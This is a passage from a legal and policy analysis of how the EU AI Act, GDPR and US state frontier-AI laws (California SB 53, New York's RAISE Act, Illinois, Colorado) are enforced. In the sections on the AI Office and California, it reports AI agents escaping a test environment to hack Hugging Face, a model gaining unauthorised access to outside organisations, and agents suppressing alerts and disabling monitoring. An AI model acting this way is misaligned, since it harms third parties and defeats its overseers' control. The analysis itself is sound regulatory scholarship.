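Nobody objected to the Irish proposals in the last two cases. The authority may have learned what its peers would accept, or they may have become less demanding. The LinkedIn case still took six years, so the Board's pressure did not make the authority faster. The Board can overrule a draft, but it has no comparable power to make an authority finish one. Giulia Gentile and Orla Lynskey argue in *Deficient by Design?* (2022) that much of the trouble comes from the GDPR's procedures, not just from particular authorities. From April 2027, a new EU regulation will give authorities 12 to 15 months to complete most cross-border investigations, with extensions for the hardest. Companies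 can also delay payment by appealing, and Ireland has so far collected only a small part of the billions in fines it has imposed.

### Who enforces the AI Act

The AI Act, which became law in August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control medical devices. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. Developers of the most advanced of these models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, including cyberattacks and loss of human control.

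The Commission's AI Office supervises the models. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office also supervises AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and those inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise the remaining AI systems.

| Rules | Main enforcer | Enforceable from | Highest fine, whichever is greater |
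|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | National authorities, AI Office for its own systems | August 2025 | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| General-purpose models | AI Office | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | Mainly national authorities | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Mainly national authorities | 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

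For developers of general-purpose models, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit once turnover exceeds €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with €800 million under the GDPR. The AI Office can also demand documents, run its own tests on a model, order changes and have a model withdrawn from the market. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over the most advanced AI.

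Under the act, the Commission "may" use each of these powers, but does not have to. A panel of independent scientists can send it a formal alert about a dangerous model, and national authorities can ask for its help, but neither can make it act. Private complainants have little chance of forcing it to act through the courts. In *Star Fruit v. Commission* (1989), a Belgian banana trader wanted the Commission to sue France over its import rules. The Court of Justice held that the Commission could choose whether to sue and that individuals could not compel it. The case did not concern fines on companies, but its reasoning resembles that of *Heckler v. Chaney*.

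A member state can delay the AI Act without refusing to enforce it, by failing to name an authority, naming one but not passing the law it needs, or giving it too few technical staff. A lax authority does less damage under the AI Act than under the GDPR, because no lead authority decides how a company is treated across Europe. If Austria ignores a dangerous hiring tool, Denmark can still order it off the Danish market. But Austrians remain exposed to the tool, and the other countries have no board through which to overrule Austria's inaction.

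### Missing authorities

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found in June 2026 that nine of the 27 had clearly done so. Another twelve had draft laws, announcements or only one of the two kinds of authority required, and six had none. Ireland was among the nine. It had given the job to 15 existing regulators and was one of the few states ready by September 2025 (Kroet, 2025).

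In November 2026 sixteen states had still not complied, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report. Ten of them had made only provisional choices, while Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had named nobody. The Future of Life Institute had counted Hungary as ready based on a government decree, so the two counts may use different criteria.

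Indifference seems a better explanation for these delays than hostility to the act. Many governments were still waiting for their parliaments, and Germany's draft law, for example, had to pass both chambers, but a government that regarded the law as urgent would probably have finished in fifteen months. According to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, the Commission may start formal proceedings against a state that misses the deadline. In November Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, was still asking it to do so.

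So far the gaps have mattered most for the banned uses. On 2 December 2026 a ban took effect on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. People can complain to their national authority, or to the AI Office about systems within its remit, and can also go to court (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). In a country with no authority, someone whose case falls outside the AI Office's remit may have to rely on a court.

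### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office began enforcing the model rules with few specialists. About 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, which cites Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. Ireland's data protection authority alone has more than 200 staff. Still, far fewer companies develop advanced models than handle personal data, and a small team can ask outside experts to test a model.

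The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date fits better with Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, which reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already received them. The AI Office asked the developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It also sent requests to companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

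According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen said the Commission sent some developers no request because it had already been in close dialogue with them. Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies, notes that they were titled "Simple request for information", a term that for AI systems means the company need not reply. The act allows fines for ignoring a request about a model, so the title may make little difference. Virkkunen told Diário de Notícias that all the companies had answered (*Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*).

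A harder case involved two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. During the summer, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The AI Office sent both companies further questions on 6 November. Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, as the act requires, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

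The companies may have a legal defence. The act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers say this covers the incidents. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that the act does not apply during testing but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The lawyers' reading of the exemption is plainer, but the Commission's answer is reasonable because a break-in at another company is no longer just a test. An agency that did not want to act could have cited the exemption and closed the file.

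The steps reported by early December were limited to questions. Virkkunen told ECO that requests for information always come first and that investigations can follow. In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, three civil society groups urged the Commission to follow up with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, withdrawal from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. Four months is short compared with the Irish cases, so the lack of a fine is weak evidence so far about the Commission's willingness to impose one.

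### The postponed duties and American pressure

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. A week beforehand, a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus delayed most of them by 16 months, and those for AI in regulated products by a year. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready and that many member states had not named their authorities. Both statements were true, but the Commission could have tackled the second problem by taking those states to court. The digital rights group epicenter.works describes a "vicious cycle of delays", in which unprepared governments give the EU a reason to postpone the duties they were supposed to enforce.

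The Commission had also changed its mind quickly. A spokesman had ruled out any pause as recently as July 2025. Between that statement and the reversal, President Trump had threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies, though the Commission insisted that its digital rules were not part of the trade talks. Leaders of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had also asked in July for a two-year pause.

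The choice of rules to postpone suggests that American pressure was not the main cause of the delay. Washington would have gained most from postponing the rules on general-purpose models, because most of the leading developers are American, but those rules became enforceable on schedule. The postponed duties fall heavily on the European manufacturers, banks and employers that build or use high-risk systems. The Omnibus also added the ban on sexual images, and National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* finds the act's core requirements unchanged.

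Trump extended the TikTok deadline by himself, but the Commission asked the European Parliament and the member states to amend the law, and they wrote fixed new dates into it. Officials were therefore not ignoring a law in force. The delay may instead be coalitional drift, reflecting a coalition that has become less keen on strict AI rules. A second postponement in 2027 would be much harder to describe as ordinary adjustment, because companies will have had more time and the standards should be finished.

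American pressure could still influence decisions about particular companies, since those decisions attract less attention than a change in the law. After Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress in November 2026, the Financial Times reported that Brussels hoped a weakened Trump would make a global agreement on AI more likely, according to Uuk. The report suggests the Commission considers Washington when it plans AI policy, but does not show that Washington has stopped the Commission from enforcing the act.

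### Central enforcement and its single point of failure

Supervision from Brussels removes the main suspicion about Dublin, because a company cannot get a lenient regulator by choosing where to put its European headquarters. It also avoids the stage where dozens of authorities argue over a draft decision, and it pools technical staff, who are scarce and take years to replace, instead of dividing them among 27 governments.

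The drawback of central enforcement is that nobody can overrule the Commission if it enforces the rules on AI models weakly. Under data protection law, ten national authorities objected to Ireland's reading of the Facebook case and won, and Norway could impose its own ban when Meta found another way to avoid asking for consent. The AI Act's board of member states can only advise. The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission, but only by a two-thirds majority of the votes cast, and it is unlikely to do so over one AI model that the Commission failed to examine.

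The Commission also has more reasons to hesitate than an independent regulator. The GDPR requires data protection authorities to be completely independent, while the AI Office is part of the Commission, a political body that negotiates trade, proposes laws and wants to attract investment in AI. In September 2025 the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, reportedly held up a competition fine on Google because he feared American retaliation. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later. Other commissioners had wanted to go ahead, and the delay became public. If the AI Office decided not to test a model, outsiders might never learn that it had considered doing so.

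An independent EU agency for AI would reduce the influence of trade policy, but it would still be a single enforcer. There would be a second enforcer if national authorities could act on a model after the Commission had failed to do so for a fixed period, though regulators might then issue conflicting orders. Under the present act, the only other governments that can enforce safety duties on the same developers are outside the EU. They include California, New York and Illinois, which have passed their own laws on advanced AI.

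## California, New York and Illinois: who can enforce the frontier AI laws

California's law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), is the oldest of the three. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and its main duties took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which it defines as companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Governor's Office promised "commonsense guardrails" that would continue to "spur innovation" in its announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

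California's SB 53, whose full text GovBuddy reproduces, concerns "catastrophic risk", the danger that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The law requires companies to disclose information, but does not set safety standards or create a licence. Different people receive the information and may act on it.

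### SB 53, duty by duty

| Duty | Who receives the information | Who may act | If that office does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public | Attorney general | Critics can complain, but the company pays no SB 53 penalty |
| Transparency report on each new model | The public | Attorney general | The same |
| Reports of serious incidents and internal risks | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | That office may pass reports on, and the attorney general may sue over a missing one | The public may never learn of the incident |
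| Whistleblower protection | Attorney general, federal authorities or managers | An employee who suffers retaliation | The employee can still sue, but only over their own treatment |

A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, and how it protects the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. The company writes the framework and must comply with it, but can change it at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The attorney general can therefore hold a company to its framework, but has little to enforce if the company promised little in it.

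A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. Large developers have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. Smaller frontier developers need only give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. The penalty section covers only large developers, so a smaller one that publishes nothing breaks the law but faces no fine under that section.

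Incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), which is part of the governor's office and coordinates the response to disasters. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours to warn the police or another suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger. Large developers also send OES regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. OES must review developers' incident reports. It may forward them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but it does not have to tell the attorney general. The public cannot obtain the reports under the state's records law. From January 2027 OES must publish an annual summary, but Johnson (2025) points out in CalMatters that it will not name the models involved.

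Only four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents. The theft of a model's weights and the loss of control over a model count only if they lead to death or bodily injury, so a company that discovers a theft may have nothing to report until someone is hurt. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Legislators had narrowed some of the categories to events that cause actual harm, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

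Whistleblower protection is the only part of SB 53 that lets private individuals sue. An employee whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents may report a danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, and can sue if the company retaliates. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The judge can also issue an immediate order protecting the employee, and the order stays in force during an appeal.

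Many employees fall outside this protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who trains models but has no safety duties must rely on California's general whistleblower law. A successful suit would compensate the employee but would not penalise the company for the reported safety problem.

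If OES neglected a duty, outsiders would have better access to the courts than the opponents of the TikTok orders did. California judges can order an official to perform a clear public duty, and they often let a citizen request such an order without showing a personal injury. A resident could probably compel OES to publish its annual summary. A court would be much less likely to order the attorney general to sue a company, because the attorney general has discretion over enforcement.

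### What a $1 million penalty deters

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. As with the TikTok penalty, what matters is the expected cost, which here depends on both detection and a successful case:

expected cost = penalty × chance of detection × chance of a successful case

Suppose officials detect one violation in five and win a penalty in half of those cases. The company then pays for one violation in ten:

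$1,000,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 = $100,000

That is a small sum for a company with revenue just above the threshold, and a negligible one for a company with revenue of $40 billion.

| | Revenue of $500 million | Revenue of $40 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty as a share of revenue | 0.2% | 0.0025% |
| Expected cost as a share of revenue | 0.02% | 0.00025% |
| Time needed to earn the maximum penalty | About 18 hours | About 13 minutes |

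If the larger company could release a model a week earlier by skipping a test that its framework requires, and the model raised its revenue by 1 percent, the extra week would be worth about $7.7 million, or 77 times the expected cost of the violation. The EU's AI Act would allow a fine of up to $1.2 billion on the same company.

The attorney general might count one episode as several violations, since SB 53 does not define what counts as a single violation. A company found to have broken its own safety promises could also lose customers, and the finding could help injured people who sue it later. For most large developers these consequences probably matter more than the fine, but like the fine, they depend on somebody discovering the violation.

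### The first year in California

California set up its reporting and review processes on time. Cal OES opened a secure portal for reports, described on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, and placed it under the state's cybersecurity centre. The California Department of Technology took public comments until June 2026 on whether the law's definitions still fit the technology. It must send recommendations to the legislature by 1 January 2027, though only a new law can change the definitions.

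The state's technical capacity is harder to judge. In late 2025 Attorney General Rob Bonta said he would hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). In February 2026 he announced an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program", according to the blogger Ho's *California Just Built an AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Neither announcement shows that his office can check a developer's technical claims itself. SB 53 does not help much, because it gives no official the power to test a model, a power the EU's AI Office has.

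*Trust but Verify*, a review for the Carnegie Endowment think tank by Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026), concludes that California still needs stronger ways to evaluate models and better information about serious incidents. The pool of specialists is so small that one co-author has since joined OES, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

The first well-known allegation of a violation came within six weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards when a model poses a high cybersecurity risk, to keep the model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI had put GPT-5.3-Codex in that category, but the group said the company had not applied the safeguards.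 OpenAI replied that high cyber risk alone does not trigger them. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

A judge would have to interpret a company's framework after the company has already explained it in its own favour. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement made reasonably and in good faith, but not a failure to follow the framework, so OpenAI could still have broken the law even if it was sincere. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026) describes the office's AI work at length but does not mention the allegation. The omission is weak evidence of indifference, because prosecutors seldom discuss complaints they are considering or have rejected.

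Bonta acted more visibly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. He opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena late that month. He sued OpenAI on 16 November, 118 days after it disclosed the attack. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports his allegations that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days, and that OpenAI has told his office it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. He also says that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls.

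In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. In a complaint quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on either side's account.

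The state's two claims rest on older law. One is public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers a whole community. The other is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and carries a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

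That is less than one maximum penalty under SB 53, but the number of violations could be much higher for the misleading statements. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under the state's consumer protection laws, at $1,250 for each deceptive communication about its pelvic mesh implants.

The older law also lets a judge order a company to change its conduct, while the enforcement section of SB 53 allows only a fine. Bonta wants OpenAI to install monitoring systems, secure its testing environments and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). For a company of OpenAI's size, such an order would matter far more than a $1 million fine.

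Bonta sued one of the companies on which California's finances depend. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that AI companies in the state attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Critics of Ireland's slow privacy enforcement blamed it on a similar dependence. The California lawsuit suggests that an industry's value to the state need not stop an elected attorney general from suing, at least after a widely reported attack, though one case does not prove that California is immune to such pressure.

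In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. One expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might help prevent a catastrophe but could also hinder OpenAI's competitors. Newsom ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents and signed two more bills on AI safeguards (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

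### Why there may be no SB 53 penalties

Bonta's October account of his AI work lists no penalties under SB 53. A lack of penalties can mean that companies obeyed the law, officials did not find the violations, or officials knew about violations and did not pursue them. Suppose developers committed 40 violations in a year, officials learned of ten, and the attorney general won one case. The public would see one penalty, the same as if there had been only one violation.

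The Hugging Face attack shows how a serious event can occur without violating the reporting duty. Nobody is known to have died, and the reported damage was far below $1 billion. The agents escaped during a test of their hacking ability, so OpenAI could argue that the deception category does not apply either. That argument could fail, because a test designed to provoke hacking is not necessarily designed to provoke deception. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Those events seem closer to deception, though a court would still have to decide whether they materially increased a catastrophic risk.

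OpenAI might still have broken SB 53 in other ways. It must comply with its own framework when it uses models internally as well as when it releases them, and it must not make materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. A prosecutor can also use a violation of another statute to prove an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The choice of that law therefore does not mean Bonta thinks OpenAI complied with SB 53.

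Violations are more likely to go undetected when outsiders cannot observe whether a company is complying. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but only the company knows whether its staff followed it when testing an unreleased model. The Midas Project could make its complaint because OpenAI had published its framework and a safety report. Outsiders could not have based a similar complaint on the confidential summaries that companies send to OES.

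The first annual reports will give limited evidence of how well the law is working. OES will publish figures on the incidents it has reviewed, and Bonta's office will publish figures on whistleblower reports. If OES lists almost no incidents even though OpenAI admits to losing control of its agents more than 80 times, the definition of an incident is probably too narrow or developers are interpreting it in their own favor. If whistleblowers report many violations and no cases follow, the problem is more likely to be enforcement. But the figures will not identify companies, so outsiders will not be able to match a particular tip with a decision not to sue.

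### New York, Illinois and two more California bills

The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, compares the three state laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The report calls this the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also sets up an AI office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. New York therefore depends less on prosecutors, because a department that already supervises complex companies will receive the incident reports and can issue rules. The department will still need to hire AI specialists.

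In New York, too, the attorney general seeks the penalties, which can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature had voted for maximums of $10 million and $30 million, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down before signing the bill. For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, a $3 million penalty equals only about 39 minutes of revenue.

Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. An earlier version of California's SB 53 required annual outside audits from 2030, according to another analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law requires companies only to describe how they use third parties. An auditor with access to internal records may find that a company skipped a promised test, which the public could not learn from the company's website. Audits thus mainly help detect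 violations, and a company may still pay no penalty if no official is willing to pursue a violation that an auditor reports.

Two California bills also deal with private checking. The 2025 form of SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and an early version gave certified developers a defence against some injury claims. The 2025 form of AB 1405 required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would take complaints about their misconduct. Both bills could bring in technical skill that the state lacks. But under SB 813, an attorney general who disliked regulation could approve a lenient certifier, whose certificates might then protect companies in court. AB 1405 is less vulnerable to this, because enrolling an auditor would not by itself make a company's audit favourable.

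### An unsympathetic governor or attorney general

Voters in all three states elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so a governor cannot dismiss an attorney general for suing an AI company. The president, by contrast, can dismiss the federal attorney general and, since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the heads of most regulatory agencies.

A California governor could weaken SB 53 through OES, whose director the governor appoints. The office could read incident reports superficially, keep them from the attorney general, or leave its technical posts empty. It can also adopt a regulation that lets companies follow a federal reporting standard instead of California's. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent or stricter, and OES must withdraw its approval if that changes, but a lenient reading of "substantially equivalent" could let companies follow a weaker rule. A governor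 could also veto any bill that updated the law's definitions, and new models might then escape the law because their developers had found ways to train them with less computing power.

An unsympathetic California attorney general could end the threat of an SB 53 penalty by declining to sue, since nobody else can seek one. They could also settle or drop the OpenAI case. District attorneys and some city attorneys could still use the Unfair Competition Law, perhaps by treating a breach of SB 53 as an unlawful practice, but that use of SB 53 is untested. Cities cannot respond with new rules of their own, because SB 53 overrides local laws on the catastrophic risks of frontier models.

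In New York, a governor who wanted the RAISE Act to fail would start with the Department of Financial Services, because the governor chooses its head, with the state senate's consent, and proposes its budget. An unsympathetic head could decline to write further rules and give the AI office too few staff to examine what developers send it. The attorney general could still sue over missing reports or false statements, but would have less technical help in proving violations. If the attorney general were the one unwilling to act, the department could keep collecting information, but companies would have little reason to fear the penalties.

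Illinois's audits would continue under an indifferent governor or attorney general, because developers have to arrange them. Officials could still let companies choose undemanding auditors or ignore the results. This will not matter immediately, because the first audits are due more than a year after the winners of the November 2026 election take office.

All three states held elections for governor and attorney general on 3 November 2026. Democrats held all six posts when the three laws passed. Term limits barred Newsom from running again, so California will have a new governor on 4 January 2027, within days of when the first OES report is due. New York's next term begins on 1 January, the day the RAISE Act takes effect, and Illinois's begins on 11 January.

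Party alone is a poor guide to what these officials will do. Newsom vetoed a stricter AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later, and Hochul cut the RAISE Act's penalties before approving it. Both governors also had reason to attract AI companies to their states. A governor can share a law's purpose and still budget little money for enforcing it, especially after a year without a visible disaster.

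The overlap between the states offers some protection. A large developer usually does business in all three, and unlike Meta in Europe it does not get one lead regulator that decides for the others. If each attorney general independently had a one in two chance of being willing to enforce, the chance that all three were unwilling would be:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

If enforcers in the three states each had an independent, even chance of being willing to act, at least one would be willing seven times out of eight. The protection is probably weaker than that, because the same campaign donors, national party or economic downturn could influence all three. A New York prosecutor can enforce only New York's law, so New York does not automatically receive confidential reports that California ignores.

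SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A federal agency could therefore excuse a company from part of the law through the terms of a contract to buy its models, even if every official in California wanted to enforce it.

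## Colorado: a state AI law opposed by the federal government

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws such as SB 53. The Trump administration has tried to stop such laws anyway, and it first went to court over Colorado's. The Colorado AI Act dealt with discrimination by automated systems, not catastrophic accidents. Colorado replaced it before it took effect and before any court had ruled on it.

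### A law replaced before it began

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the act in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" systems, which help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home, a school place or medical treatment. Developers and users of these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" against protected groups, such as racial minorities. Proskauer (2026), a law firm that advises employers, lists risk management programmes, impact assessments, annual reviews and disclosures among their duties. The act was due to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026.

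Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on 9 April 2026. It argued that the First Amendment protects an AI model as a form of expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026). It also claimed that Colorado's AI law was vague, burdened interstate commerce and violated the Equal Protection Clause, which limits how far states may treat people differently by race or sex. The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April. The judge had to let it join because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 allows the federal government into any equal protection case that its attorney general certifies as important.

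Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* outlines the department's two arguments. The first was that the act compelled discrimination by making companies prevent unintended disparities. Suppose a hiring tool that never sees an applicant's race recommends 50 percent of white applicants and 30 percent of black applicants. An employer afraid of being sued might adjust the tool by race until the rates matched. But the employer could instead drop a test unrelated to the job. Federal law has also long held employers liable for some unintended disparities.

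The second argument was stronger because the act exempted discrimination intended to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", and the Supreme Court had rejected race-conscious university admissions in 2023. Harmeet Dhillon, head of the Justice Department's civil rights division, said such laws made companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology", referring to diversity, equity and inclusion (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

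On 27 April a magistrate judge approved a pause that all the parties had accepted. Legislators introduced a replacement bill on 1 May, and it passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May.

The new law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, mainly requires companies to give people information. A company that lets an automated system influence an important decision must tell the person affected. If the outcome is unfavourable, the company must explain the system's role within 30 days and offer a human review. The new law drops the earlier duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026), along with the requirements for risk management programmes and annual impact assessments (Holland & Knight, 2026). The attorney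 general must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, and private individuals gain no new right to sue.

The pause covers the new law too. The order, which appears in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), bars the attorney general from even investigating violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has until 28 days after Colorado adopts detailed rules to make that request. If the state adopts them on 1 January 2027, xAI files on the 29 January deadline, and the judge takes three months to rule, the attorney general could not act on violations that occur up to 13 May. As written, the order protects every company, not just xAI, and prevents the state from pursuing those violations later. The new law could therefore go unenforced for more than four months although no judge has found fault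 with it.

Weiser accepted these terms. The law firm Jenner & Block described him as already sceptical of the act, and another firm, Lowenstein Sandler (2026), says he confirmed that he would not enforce the original version that summer. His promise had a firmer basis than Attorney General Bondi's letters on TikTok, because a court approved it and the legislature was preparing to change the law.

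### How much the federal government changed

Polis had urged legislators for two years to revise the act, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). Businesses objected to its broad risk management duties and impact assessments. This pressure began, and the act was postponed, before Trump's executive order of December 2025. The act's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News (2026) that it had been "pretty aggressive" and that he might have been ahead of his time.

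The contents of the rewrite also suggest that it had several causes. It removed the diversity exemption that the Justice Department had attacked and the programmes and assessments that businesses disliked. The department had also objected to the monitoring of systems, so the two sets of complaints overlap, and the text alone doesn't show which mattered more.

Colorado would probably have weakened its act even without the lawsuit. The bill appeared a week after the department joined the suit, which looks like evidence of federal pressure, but legislators had to act in early May anyway because the session was about to end and the old act was due to take effect on 30 June. Democrats controlled both chambers, and few of them can have wanted to help Trump. The suit did make it riskier to keep the act as it was, and it gave Weiser a reason to promise not to enforce it.

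### The federal tools and their legal force

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025) is Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025. It calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and Colorado's act is the only state law it singles out. An executive order instructs federal agencies. State law must yield to the Constitution, treaties, acts of Congress and rules Congress has authorised, but not to a president's policy. The order directs agencies to act "consistent with applicable law".

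| Tool | What it does | Force against a state law |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365 | Tells agencies to oppose burdensome state AI laws | None by itself |
| Justice Department lawsuits | Ask a court to block a law | Binding if the court agrees |
| Broadband funding condition | Withholds money from states with "onerous" AI laws | None on the law, and only as much money as the broadband statute lets the government withhold |
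| Federal Trade Commission statement | Explains how the agency reads its own statute | None unless a court accepts the reading |
| Federal Communications Commission standard | Might replace state reporting rules | Binding only if Congress gave the agency that power |

The order created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department solely to challenge state AI laws. The order suggested arguing that such laws regulate interstate commerce unconstitutionally or conflict with federal rules, but in Colorado the department relied on equal protection. That argument would be of little use against the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, which do not regulate discrimination. The Supreme Court also weakened the commerce argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld a California pork law that mostly affected farms in other states.

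On 5 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate the department's criminal and civil work on AI. National Law Review (2026) reports that its stated priorities are misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, but that it also absorbs the earlier task force and advises on legislation that avoids "burdensome regulation". The new task force has no power over state laws beyond the department's existing power to sue. The same officials will therefore coordinate prosecutions for the misuse of AI and lawsuits against states that regulate it.

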